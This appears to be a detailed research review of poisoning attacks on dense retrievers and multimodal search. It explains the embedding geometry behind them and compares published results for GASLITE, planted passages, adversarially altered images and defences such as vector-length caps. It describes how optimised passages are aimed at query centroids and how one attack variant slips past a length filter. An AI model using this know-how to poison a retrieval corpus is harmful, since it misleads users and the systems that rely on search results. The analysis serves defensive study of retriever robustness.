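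These findings are about word vectors in models trained to predict words, so they do not show that a retriever's passage embeddings form a cone. The mechanism Gao and colleagues described doesn't carry over directly either, because it depends on a vocabulary of competing output words. Most of the smaller retrievers start from an encoder such as BERT and are trained further. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that such encoders do not collapse into a narrow cone during fine-tuning, although their word vectors are not ideally isotropic beforehand.

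A retriever does inherit a starting point. Khreis, Nasr and Hilal (2026), in *Isotropy-Optimized Contrastive Learning for Semantic Course Recommendation*, embedded the descriptions of 512 engineering courses by averaging plain BERT's token vectors. Random pairs of courses had a mean cosine of 0.818. Some of that similarity is due to the shared subject of engineering, but BERT also matched students to courses very poorly, with a hit rate of 3.3%.

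### What contrastive training does to the offset

In theory, contrastive training should remove the offset. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the loss rewards when the number of non-matching examples M is very large. Let f be an encoder whose outputs have length 1, let x and y be a matching pair, let x′ be an unrelated example, and let τ be the temperature. As M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

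−(1/τ) E[ f(x)·f(y) ] + Eₓ[ log Eₓ′ exp( f(x)·f(x′)/τ ) ]

where E stands for an average. The first term measures alignment, and it is lowest when matching texts have identical embeddings. The second measures uniformity. It is lowest when the embeddings are spread evenly over the whole sphere, provided that some encoder can achieve this. An even spread has a mean of zero, so an encoder that minimised both terms would have no offset at all.

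The second term also bounds the offset directly. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, the term is at least c/τ, where c is the mean cosine between random pairs. This lower bound rises with the offset.

In experiments, the offset does shrink, at least at moderate temperatures. *SimCSE* (2021), which applied contrastive training to sentence embeddings, reports that the objective reduces anisotropy both in theory and in practice. After Khreis and colleagues trained their course model at a temperature of 0.2, the mean cosine between random courses dropped from 0.818 to 0.016. That drop can't be attributed to the contrastive loss alone, because they also added a loss term that rewarded a mean of zero.

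Encoders often can't achieve perfect uniformity. Wang and Isola point out that an encoder may be unable to fill the sphere if its inputs vary in fewer dimensions than the embedding has. They also note that any distribution with a mean of zero minimises the average dot product between pairs. For example, the average would still be zero if half the embeddings were at one point and half at the opposite point. A low average cosine between random texts is therefore good evidence against a mean offset but gives little information about uneven variance.

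There is a more basic reason why an offset can survive training. Suppose every embedding has a component of size a in one shared direction, and let r be the cosine between the remaining parts of two texts. The full cosine between the texts is then

a² + (1 − a²)r

The a² appears in the scores of the matching passage and every rival, so it cancels in the loss, which depends only on differences between scores. In the two-part formula, the offset raises the uniformity term and lowers the alignment term by the same amount, a²/τ. The remaining loss is exactly that of an encoder with no offset and a temperature of τ/(1 − a²). The offset's only disadvantage is that it reduces contrast, because it multiplies all differences between scores by 1 − a². Whoever trains the model can restore the contrast by lowering the temperature.

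When scores are plain dot products and the embeddings are not normalised to a fixed length, even this penalty can disappear. Adding the same vector to every passage embedding changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the loss does not change. If a separate passage encoder starts with such an offset, removing it would not lower the loss.

### Low temperature and the E5 models

E5 is the clearest case of a strong retriever with a large offset. In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) started the base and large versions from BERT and trained them on about 270 million text pairs, such as a Reddit post and a comment on it. They set the temperature to 0.01 and, as with DPR, took the non-matches from the same batch of 32,768 pairs.

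Users soon noticed the high scores. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user karmiq reported in *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity* that a multilingual E5 model gave "cat" and "clock" a cosine of 0.87, while a multilingual version of the small MiniLM model gave them 0.04. Another user, GiliGold, reported a cosine of 0.82 between the word "here" and the random letters "ajkshdk" in *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*.

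The developers attribute the high cosines to the training temperature. On Hugging Face's *multilingual e5 base* page, they write that cosines of about 0.7 to 1.0 are "a known and expected behavior" of training at a temperature of 0.01. They give the same explanation for an English model on the *e5 small v2* page. Replying to karmiq, one developer added that models from the sentence-transformers library, including MiniLM, use 0.05 by default. The developer wrote that the lower temperature squeezes the scores into a narrow range but improved the ranking in preliminary experiments.

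At a low temperature, contrastive training can separate a match from unrelated passages even when their cosines with the query are all high. Suppose a query has a cosine of 0.90 with its matching passage and the same lower cosine with each of 32,767 unrelated passages. For the softmax in the loss to assign the match a probability of 99%, the gap between the two cosines has to be about 15 times the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, the gap is 0.15, so the unrelated passages can stay at 0.75. At 0.05, the gap is 0.75, so they have to come down to 0.15.

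*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) describes the same effect in terms of how hard training pushes away each non-matching example. The push is proportional to the exponential of the example's score divided by the temperature. If one passage is 0.1 less similar to the query than another, it gets about one seventh of the other's push at a temperature of 0.05, but less than one twenty-thousandth at 0.01. At low temperature, training therefore pushes away near misses almost exclusively and leaves clearly unrelated texts where they are. The paper also warns that at extremely low temperatures, only the nearest one or two examples count and performance suffers badly.

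The developers' answer is incomplete, however. A low temperature allows an offset to remain, but nothing in the loss requires one, and an encoder with unrelated texts at a cosine of 0 would do at least as well. The offset probably comes from the language model that training started with. The small course experiment fits this reading:

| | Plain BERT | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
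| Mean cosine, random courses | 0.818 | 0.016 | 0.115 | 0.469 |
| Hit rate | 3.3% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 92.5% |

Contrastive training reduced the offset at every temperature, but by far the least at 0.01, the setting used for E5. This is a single experiment with 512 courses and 600 synthetic student statements, and the extra loss term probably made the offsets smaller. Khreis and colleagues also measured how evenly the variance was spread across dimensions, using IsoScore, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread. It rose from 0.031 at the highest temperature to 0.082 at the lowest. Lowering the temperature therefore left more of one form of anisotropy, the mean offset, but slightly less of the other, uneven variance.

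Developers have a good reason to keep the temperature low. *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Retrieval was significantly worse at 0.4 than at 0.1, and the models got worse at reordering a list of candidates as the temperature rose. Developers also have little reason to worry about the offset in normal use. The E5 developers tell users that only the relative order of scores matters, and a reply on Hugging Face's *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH* page makes the same point about another family of models.

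That reassurance holds for genuine passages, which all have roughly the same amount of the shared component, but a planted passage can have more.

### How much the offset helps a central vector

A simple model illustrates how much this could help the attacker, though it is not a published result. It makes the strong assumptions that every query and passage embedding has length 1 and a component of size a in the same direction, that the remaining parts have no direction in common, and that the attacker can write a passage whose embedding points exactly in the shared direction.

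This central passage has a cosine of a with every query. A genuine passage whose remaining part has a cosine of r with the query's remaining part scores a² + (1 − a²)r, as before. The central passage ranks higher if

a > a² + (1 − a²)r

Subtracting a² from both sides gives a(1 − a) > (1 − a)(1 + a)r, and dividing by (1 − a)(1 + a) leaves

r < a/(1 + a)

With a = 0.5, unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.25, and the central passage outranks any genuine passage whose r is below 0.33. This threshold rises toward 0.5 as a approaches 1 but never reaches it, so if k genuine passages have an r of at least 0.5 with a query, the central passage stays out of that query's top k however large the offset is.

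In the model, the mean cosine of unrelated texts equals a², so the control measurements by Ben-Tov and Sharif give a rough value of a for the five retrievers in their study that use cosine similarity.

| Retriever | Mean cosine, unrelated texts | Implied a | Limit on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| aMPNet | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
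| E5 | 0.685 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

On aMPNet, a passage with even slight relevance to the query outranks the central one. On E5, a genuine passage needs an r above 0.45, or a full cosine above 0.83, to do so. The E5 developers describe scores running from about 0.7 to 1.0, so when a query has several good matches, they could easily exceed that threshold. In a collection of millions of passages, most queries probably have good matches. On most retrievers, a single GASLITE passage aimed at queries of every kind reached the top ten for none of them.

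Under this model, an offset should also shrink the spread of scores between unrelated texts, multiplying it by 1 − a². If aMPNet's standard deviation of 0.064 is taken as the value with no offset, GTR-T5 should have 0.039 and E5 should have 0.020. The measured values are 0.047 and 0.021. Arctic does not fit, since its predicted spread is 0.053 and its measured spread is 0.028, so a single shared component does not fully describe every retriever.

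The assumption that the attacker can reach the shared direction exactly is the most doubtful one. An ordinary passage already has a cosine of a with that direction, so in a narrow cone the attacker needs text that is closer to the centre than text normally gets. If the planted passage has a cosine of b with the shared direction, and the rest of its embedding is unrelated to the queries, its cosine with each query is ab. The limit on r becomes

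a(b − a)/(1 − a²)

For b = 0.9, this gives 0.27 at a = 0.5 and 0.19 at E5's value of 0.83. An attacker who can't raise b above 0.9 would do better against the smaller offset.

How close real text can get to a target vector depends on the model. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, searched for text to match the best attack vectors for particular topics on the retriever BGE-large. The passages they found had a mean cosine of 0.864 with those vectors. That gap is large enough to matter in this model, although the targets were not the centre of the whole query set.

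### The GASLITE comparison

If the model is right, retrievers with a larger offset should be easier to attack, other things being equal. The main evidence comes from GASLITE, an attack that Ben-Tov and Sharif developed and tested on nine popular retrievers. Five rank by cosine similarity and four (Contriever, Contriever-MS, ANCE and mMPNet) by dot product. Earlier attack studies had focused on dot-product retrievers, particularly Contriever.

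The collection was MS MARCO, with 8.8 million passages. The attacker could read all of the retriever's weights but not change them, and could not read the collection. Each planted passage began with a fixed malicious statement, followed by 100 tokens optimised to bring the whole passage close to the centroid of the target queries. The researchers scored the finished text as the retriever would read it, because optimised tokens can turn into different tokens when a system converts them to text and back. They found that this was the main weakness of an earlier method.

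The researchers tested attacks on three kinds of target. The easiest was a single known query. Concept-specific attacks targeted all queries about one subject, such as Harry Potter. For each of eight subjects, the researchers used half the queries to make the passages and the other half for testing. Indiscriminate attacks targeted queries on every subject. The attacker had a random 25,000 training queries, and the researchers tested the passages on about 7,000 others. In both the concept-specific and indiscriminate settings, they measured top-ten success on queries that had not been used to make the passages.

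For concept-specific attacks with ten passages, they also calculated how well a perfect attack would do by inserting the centroids themselves as vectors, with no text behind them. GASLITE achieved most of that success on every retriever, so the differences between retrievers must come mostly from where the queries and genuine passages lie, rather than from how hard each network makes it to find suitable text.

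Among the cosine retrievers, E5 was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM. The offset explanation predicts this, because unrelated texts have a mean cosine of 0.685 in E5 and 0.016 in MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif also plotted the mean cosine of random text pairs against the success of single-passage attacks on one subject, and retrievers with higher similarity between random texts tended to be easier to attack. They suggest this is because queries spread over a wider region need more passages to cover them. They present the pattern as a correlation and the reason as a hypothesis, and leave the question of cause to future work. They also link attack success to the similarity measure (attacks on dot-product retrievers produced unusually long vectors) and the variety of the target queries.

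The plot uses concept-specific attacks, which weakens its support for the offset explanation. Queries about one subject are similar to one another even in a retriever with no offset. Suppose their remaining parts have a mean cosine of 0.4. By the square-root identity, the best passage then has an average cosine of 0.63 with them when a is 0, so it beats genuine passages with an r below 0.63. E5's offset raises this limit only to 0.68. For queries on every subject, it raises the limit from 0 to 0.45. If the simple model is roughly right, the offset should help indiscriminate attacks a great deal and attacks on one subject only a little.

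A small change in the limit could still affect many queries if their entry thresholds are close together. But E5 and MiniLM also differ in size, training data and embedding dimension, and any of these might explain the gap. A fair test would compare two retrievers that differ only in their offset.

### Evidence from later retrievers

Pathak and Sharma offer evidence on why a passage that matches many queries on one topic might also match queries on others. They divided 100,000 passages into 500 topics and compared the centroid of each topic's queries with the centroid of all the queries. Across five encoders, the average cosine between the two ranged from 0.47 for MiniLM, the least anisotropic by this measure, to 0.96 for a large E5 model. When the cosine is high, moving a passage towards one topic's queries also moves it towards the queries on other topics. They also searched for a vector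 that would be popular within one topic but unpopular overall, and did not find one.

This fits the offset explanation well, but more than half of the passages were about finance and most of the rest were biomedical, so some of the alignment may reflect shared subject matter. Pathak and Sharma claim only that the directions are aligned, not that the offset is the sole cause of hubs.

The other evidence is a second correlation, between the average cosine of 100,000 random pairs of passages and the success of a poisoning attack. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports both for seven recent retrievers. It leaves out Contriever because that model's sensitivity to vector length would have distorted the comparison. The correlation was 0.91 on MS MARCO, but it mostly reflects the difference between two groups of retrievers. With 50 planted passages, the attack's top-20 success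 rate was below 1% on four of the seven and between 6% and 10% on the other three.

The ranking of the retrievers also changes with the queries. With one retriever, Linq, the success rate was 0.7% on MS MARCO, 14.8% on Natural Questions and 43.8% on HotpotQA. The last two collections both come from Wikipedia, so the offset of the stored passages is unlikely to explain the threefold difference between them, and the kind of question evidently matters as well.

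The same researchers also tried to use the correlation to make a retriever more robust, by penalising high average cosine during training. They concluded that the penalty was not enough by itself.

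## The case that vector length and training coverage are the cause

Contriever, on which one planted passage was retrieved for 84.2% of queries, has two unusual weaknesses. It ranks by dot product, which favors long vectors, and its developers trained it without real search queries. On this view, such weaknesses in particular models cause the worst results, and any geometry that all retrievers share contributes much less. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that Contriever, a common choice in attack studies, is too unusual to represent other retrievers.

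### What a longer vector gains

Suppose a planted passage has cosines of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 with four query vectors of length 1, and each query has an entry threshold of 0.7. The table gives the passage's dot product with each query as the passage vector gets longer without changing direction.

| Length of passage vector | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
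| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

At length 1 the passage appears in no list, at length 2 it appears in one, and at length 4 it appears in three. Its score with the fourth query falls as the length grows, because its vector points away from that query. Lengthening a vector raises its scores only with queries it already points towards, so Ben-Tov and Sharif's remark that in theory a long enough vector would rank highly for any query is true only of those queries. Under cosine similarity, the passage would keep the scores in the first row at any vector length.

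In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) prove that only the length of the passage vector can change a ranking, since lengthening the query vector multiplies all of that query's scores by the same factor.

A mean offset reduces the extra length a passage needs to rank first for every query. In the simple model of an offset, a planted central passage has a cosine of a with every query. If its vector has length L and all the others have length 1, it scores La, while a genuine passage can score at most 1. When L is greater than 1/a, the planted passage therefore ranks first for every query, even those with several excellent matches that cosine similarity would have ranked above it. L must exceed 2 for an offset of 0.5 and 5 for an offset of 0.2.

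### Planted passages with long vectors

On some retrievers, attackers can make passages whose vectors are much longer than those of genuine passages. In their reproduction study, Li and colleagues measured vector lengths in ArguAna, a collection of 8,674 debate arguments. Passages made to attack Contriever had vectors of length 8.51, compared with 1.69 for genuine passages. A vector five times as long needs only a fifth of the cosine to get the same score. On Dragon+, a newer dot-product retriever that resisted the attack much better, the lengths were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of only 8%.

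Ben-Tov and Sharif found the same pattern with GASLITE. On the dot-product retrievers, their planted passages had unusually long vectors, and the attack succeeded more often on the retrievers where the vectors were longer. The effect also appears in the scores for a single known query. On Contriever, GASLITE's passages had an average dot product of 3.45 with their target query, compared with 1.41 for passages that just contained the query (stuffing).

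The table compares all nine retrievers. The third column is GASLITE's average score for a known query divided by the score from stuffing. The last two columns give top-ten success rates, in percent, for one passage aimed at a single subject and for 100 passages aimed at queries of every kind.

| Retriever | Similarity | GASLITE ÷ stuffing | 1 passage, one subject | 100 passages, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
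| Contriever | dot product | 2.45 | 99.9 | 93.6 |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 2.25 | 99.2 | 53.9 |
| ANCE | dot product | 1.01 | 29.2 | 12.9 |
| mMPNet | dot product | 1.52 | 24.7 | 5.7 |
| Arctic | cosine | 1.31 | 51.4 | 18.6 |
| E5 | cosine | 1.10 | 42.6 | 9.5 |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 1.22 | 17.0 | 3.4 |
| MiniLM | cosine | 1.58 | 12.4 | 0.9 |
| aMPNet | cosine | 1.59 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product retrievers are more vulnerable than cosine ones. This conclusion depends heavily on the two versions of Contriever. Without them, the average success of one passage on one subject is 27% for the dot-product retrievers and 26% for the cosine ones, and two cosine retrievers, Arctic and E5, were more vulnerable than the dot-product retrievers ANCE and mMPNet.

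A retriever that ranks by dot product isn't necessarily easy to exploit. Ben-Tov and Sharif do not know what limits the length of planted vectors on mMPNet. That model's ratio of 1.52 is no higher than the ratios for MiniLM and aMPNet, where all of the gain comes from direction, so the attack may have found little extra length on mMPNet. The explanation for ANCE is more obvious, because its last step is layer normalisation, which rescales the coordinates of every embedding to a standard spread and leaves little room for a long vector.

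### Limiting the length

If vector length is the main problem on Contriever, capping it should stop the attack. Zhong and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with their 50 planted passages. They scaled every passage vector longer than a chosen limit down to that limit, without changing its direction.

| Maximum length | Attack success, top 20 | Retrieval accuracy, top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.4% | 56.7% |
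| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| cosine similarity | 0.0% | 49.8% |

These passages evidently owed nearly all their success to vector length. But the researchers made them without a length limit, so we can't tell from this test how well an attack designed for the limit would do. Ben-Tov and Sharif provide a partial answer for Contriever-MS. A filter that discarded any passage with a longer vector than the longest genuine one removed GASLITE's usual passages, which otherwise succeeded on almost every query about their subject. A version of the attack that favoured shorter vectors had a success rate of 9.6% with the filter in place. They expect that further tuning could raise this rate, so 9.6% is better read as a minimum.

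Limiting vector length has no effect on retrievers that already use cosine similarity. In one test on E5, Ben-Tov and Sharif promoted an invented phone brand in a collection that also held 200 new passages advertising its competitors. Ten planted passages put the brand in the top ten for 76.2% of phone-buying questions that they had not used in the attack, while ten copies of the plain advertisement never appeared there. Vector length can't have contributed to this result, because E5 ranks passages by cosine similarity.

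Normalisation also removes vector length, which carries information about relevance. Feng and Watanabe trained Contriever further on 82,000 MS MARCO examples, using four scoring rules that remove the length of the query vector, the passage vector, both or neither. The table gives the results on BEIR, a collection of varied search tests, and BRIGHT, whose queries require more reasoning. Scores are in nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages are ranked near the top.

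| Length removed in training and search | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| neither (dot product) | 43.5 | 12.5 |
| query only | 44.0 | 12.7 |
| passage only | 42.5 | 9.8 |
| both (cosine) | 41.0 | 7.4 |

Removing only the passage's length is the most relevant option for defence, though Feng and Watanabe did not study attacks. At search time this rule ranks passages exactly as cosine similarity does, so a planted passage gains nothing from a long vector. The query's length still affects training, where it acts like a temperature that varies from query to query, and this produces a better retriever than training with cosine. With RetroMAE, another retriever, this rule gave the best BEIR score of the four, 41.2 compared with 40.1 for the dot product. When Feng and Watanabe trained Contriever to use passage length and then ignored it at search time, its score dropped from 33.4 to 27.3, so an operator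 who wants to remove length is better off retraining than switching an existing retriever to cosine.

### Training coverage

Contriever's other weakness is its training. It is the only one of the nine retrievers in the GASLITE study that had not been trained on MS MARCO, the source of the test queries. Even stuffing, or filling a single passage with sample queries about one subject, got that passage into the top ten for 16% of other queries about the subject on Contriever, and for none on the other eight retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are more vulnerable to attack on queries unlike those in their training data, as image classifiers are on unfamiliar images.

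This is plausible because Contriever's training compared only spans cut from documents, which provided little signal that a list of questions is a poor answer to a question.

The best available test compares Contriever with its fine-tuned version, because the two share an architecture and a scoring rule. In GASLITE's results, fine-tuning on MS MARCO cut the success of 100 passages aimed at all subjects from 93.6% to 53.9%, but barely changed the success of a single passage aimed at one subject. Fine-tuning seems to make it harder for a passage to match queries on many subjects while preserving the advantage of a long vector.

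Better training coverage should help most on the kind of query used in fine-tuning, and the 2023 attack provides a way to check this. In the rerun by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on MS MARCO cut one planted passage's success rate by less than half on Natural Questions, but from 62.3% to 9.8% on MS MARCO. With 50 passages, however, the attack on the fine-tuned model still succeeded on 95.3% of MS MARCO queries. Zhong and colleagues had reported 34.9%, so the two results for this model again differ widely. The rerun's MS MARCO figures may also be imprecise, because its results for 50 passages are all whole multiples of 1/43, which suggests a test on only 43 queries rather than the 6,980 the paper lists.

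Other retrievers fit the coverage explanation less consistently. ANCE, trained on MS MARCO, was harder to attack there (11.6% with 50 passages) than on Natural Questions (34.5%). But DPR-nq, trained only on Natural Questions, was no easier to attack on MS MARCO.

Fine-tuning also makes Contriever a much better retriever, raising its nDCG@10 on MS MARCO from 20.6 to 40.7. If genuine answers score higher relative to everything else, entry thresholds rise, and a planted passage needs a higher score to be retrieved. The comparison can't separate this effect from that of familiarity with the queries. Training on more real queries is also unlikely to cover strings of optimised tokens, so that part of the gap in training coverage remains.

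Results on newer retrievers depend on the strength of the attack. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* found that newer retrievers are harder to poison and that larger Qwen3 models tend to be more robust. Using the GASLITE attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) was about as exposed to attacks on one subject as their nine older retrievers were on average.

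### Ordinary passages that score too highly

Training can also make a retriever rank some ordinary passages above better answers. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of passages that both contained the answer to a question but differed in one other respect. The retrievers scored a passage higher if it was shorter, gave the answer earlier, used the same form of a name as the question, or repeated that name.

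A harder test with 250 questions combined these preferences. For each question, one passage named the subject twice and added a sentence about it that lacked the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences on either side. Contriever preferred the passage with the answer in 0.4% of cases, and its fine-tuned version in 0.8%. The best model tested, ReasonIR-8B, did so in 8.0%.

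Fayyaz and colleagues attribute a different failure to unsupervised training. When two passages differed mainly in whether their opening sentence contained the answer, plain Contriever tended to score the one without it higher, while the Dragon models clearly scored the one with it higher. Supervised training therefore appears to help a retriever recognise answers without removing its bias toward short, repetitive text. It may even worsen some biases. Coelho and colleagues, whom Fayyaz and colleagues cite, found that the bias toward early information appears during contrastive pre-training and grows with fine-tuning on MS MARCO.

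In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting queries with a language model would reduce retrievers' biases. Across six retrievers and four preferences, 21 of the 24 combinations showed a statistically significant bias with the original queries and 13 with the rewritten ones. The average t-statistic, which divides the mean difference in score by its standard error, fell from 8.72 to 4.02. Much of that improvement may be superficial, because they attribute it to more variable scores, which lower a t-statistic even if the average preference stays the same. The preference for short text remained the strongest, which they take as a sign that it lies in the passage embeddings themselves.

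This research supports the idea that training affects which passages score too highly. It gives less support to blaming only a few badly trained models, since every retriever tested failed the combined test. It is also weak evidence about hubs, because the misleading passages named the subject of the question. They might rank first for many questions about one person or town, but nothing in the experiments suggests they would rank highly for unrelated questions.

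### Tokens that pull similarity towards the average

Some single tokens change a text's similarity to almost every other text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, found 868 of these "sticky tokens" in 40 embedding models. When they repeatedly inserted one into a sentence, that sentence's cosine similarity to others moved towards the model's average, whatever the sentences meant. In the base version of Sentence-T5, for example, repeating the Romanian word "lucrarea" moved the similarities to about 0.8. Vector length doesn't contribute to this effect, because cosine similarity ignores it.

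Many sticky tokens are special or unused vocabulary entries, or fragments of words from several languages. A model has probably had little training on them, which fits the coverage explanation. Chen and colleagues also found that sticky tokens dominate the model's internal attention, so the rest of the text has less influence.

A sticky token is not enough to make a text a hub. It pulls the text's similarities towards the average for unrelated texts, which is lower than a central passage's similarity to the queries. This raises the text's similarity to others that it matched unusually badly, but an average score is far too low for the top ten of a large collection. The text also loses similarity to queries that it matched well, which is consistent with the drop in retrieval accuracy when the tokens were inserted into NFCorpus, a medical collection. Accuracy fell by more than half for some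 models.

The number of sticky tokens doesn't predict a retriever's exposure to planted passages either. Chen and colleagues found 24 in aMPNet, the hardest to attack of the nine retrievers tested in GASLITE, compared with 21 in MiniLM and 16 in GTR-T5.

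## The case that the gap between queries and stored items is the cause

In the simple offset model, queries and stored items share one direction. In some systems their directions differ, with the queries in one region of the space and the stored items in another. Every genuine item is then some distance from every query, even the queries it answers, so a planted item located among the queries can outrank all the genuine ones.

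A three-dimensional example shows the effect. The first coordinate is the same for all queries, the third is the same for all stored items, and the second represents meaning. Two queries are at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), and their matching items are at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). Each query has a cosine of 0.48 with its match and −0.48 with the other item, so the retriever ranks the match first. If an item is then planted at (1, 0, 0), it has a cosine of 0.6 with both queries and ranks above both matches.

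Suppose instead that the stored items are on the queries' side, at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). The matches score 0.96 and the wrong items score 0. The planted item still scores 0.6, so it comes second for both queries. In both arrangements the match leads the wrong item by 0.96, so contrastive training does not favor the second arrangement over the first. But the planted item outscores the matches only in the first.

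### The modality gap

The best-studied case is search across different kinds of data, or modalities, such as finding a photograph from a caption. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, does this with an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on matching pairs. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in completely separate regions, and called this the modality gap. They also found it in models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

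They measured the gap as the distance between the centroid of the images and the centroid of the texts. For CLIP this was 0.82, on 5,000 photographs with captions. When all embeddings have length 1, the distance follows from three average cosines:

gap² = (mean cosine between queries) + (mean cosine between items) − 2 × (mean cosine between queries and items)

The gap is therefore wide when queries resemble one another and items resemble one another, but queries don't resemble items.

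Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to both the encoders' initial weights and their training. Even an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a common image network, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, so the embeddings from two encoders start out apart. When Liang and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 with ordinary initial weights, and from 0.04 to 0.75 when they first aligned the text embeddings with the image embeddings.

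The gap depends on temperature, as the offset does. CLIP's final temperature is 0.01, the same as E5's, and at that temperature, shifting the trained model's image and text embeddings towards each other raised the loss. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. Further training at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced the gap or closed it.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can leave a gap in place. The proof assumes that the two sets start as tight clusters far apart. Gradient descent first removes the variation within each cluster along the line between the two clusters. Then, if every item receives the same total weight in the loss, training aligns the matching pairs in all other directions and leaves the gap unchanged. The gap is then perpendicular to the differences within each set, as in the example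 with three coordinates, so it doesn't affect how genuine items rank against one another.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposals, including insufficient training and training data in which the two modalities carry different information. The cause matters less to an attacker than the size of the gap and whether a planted item can cross it.

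### One altered photograph and 25,000 captions

The strongest evidence that a planted item can cross the gap comes from *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024). The collection in its main test was 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes. The queries were the photographs' 25,000 captions, five for each.

They assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and a small sample of queries but does not know what is in the collection. The attacker starts from any image, such as an advertisement, and changes each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, which leaves the picture recognisable. The attacker chooses the changes to bring the image's embedding as close as possible in direction to the centroid of 100 randomly chosen captions. The researchers added the altered image to the collection and ranked everything by cosine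 similarity. They repeated the test with 100 separately made images.

On ImageBind, a model that embeds six modalities in one space, the altered image came first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. The strongest natural hub came first for 102, while an equal split would have given each photograph five. The attack reduced the share of captions for which the correct photograph came first from 48.4% to 10.9%. The correct photograph was still in the top ten almost as often (79.8%, down from 81.0%), because a single hub takes up only one place.

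The result also holds for audio. In a search test with 816 audio clips and their captions, one altered clip ranked first for 52.2% of captions on ImageBind and 58.0% on another model, AudioCLIP.

### Why the altered image beats the correct one

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with average cosines from ImageBind.

| Pair | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| a random image and the captions | 0.014 |
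| a random caption and the other captions | 0.219 |
| a random image and the other images | 0.292 |
| an image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| the altered image and the captions | 0.392 |
| the captions' centre and the captions | 0.454 |

The altered image is closer to a typical caption than that caption's own photograph is. By the square-root identity, the best possible average for a central vector is √0.219, or 0.468. The measured average is 0.454, and the small difference could come from averaging over different samples. The altered image doesn't quite reach the centre, since its average of 0.392 implies a cosine of about 0.86 with the centre's direction.

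However, the altered image ranks first only if it outscores all 5,000 photographs, not just the correct one. For more than half of the captions, some wrong photograph already outscored the correct one before the attack. The altered image still ranked first for about 85% of captions, so a central vector must usually score higher than any genuine photograph.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of how much of this is due to the gap, though Zhang and colleagues did not make this calculation. From the formula above, ImageBind's gap is √(0.219 + 0.292 − 0.028), or about 0.70. The captions share a component of length about 0.468, the images share one of about 0.540, and the two are nearly perpendicular. If the images' shared component pointed in the same direction as the captions', with everything else unchanged, the cosine between a random image and a caption would be 0.468 × 0.540, or 0.253,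 instead of 0.014. Every genuine image would gain the same 0.239, so their order would stay the same, but the average for a correct pair would rise from 0.311 to 0.550.

The best possible hub would still average 0.468, because that figure depends only on the captions. Its average would be 0.157 above that of the correct pairs with the gap and 0.082 below it without the gap. The calculation assumes that the shared components are perpendicular to everything that carries meaning, which Chowers and colleagues' theory describes but real models only approximate. If the calculation is roughly right, the hub scores fairly well with every caption because the captions are bunched together, and the gap keeps the correct photographs from scoring higher.

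The planted item's position among the queries also matters. In another test, Zhang and colleagues aimed the altered image at a medoid, the most central of the actual captions, instead of the centroid. The image came first for only 11.8% of the captions, compared with 85.1% when aimed at the centroid. A real caption has its own meaning, which moves it away from the others, whereas the centroid keeps what the captions have in common and averages out most of the rest. The advantage therefore comes from the gap combined with the empty centre of the query region.

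### Searching images with images

If the gap matters, a hub should match fewer queries when queries and stored items are of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs. The collection held 200 images, one for each species, and the queries were 5,724 other photographs of those species. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the altered image ranked first or in the top ten. The two OpenCLIP models are open versions of CLIP with different image encoders.

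| Model | Captions, first | Captions, top 10 | Bird photos, first | Bird photos, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1 | 99.0 | 5.5 | 87.7 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0 | 87.5 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4 | 98.9 | 4.1 | 90.7 |
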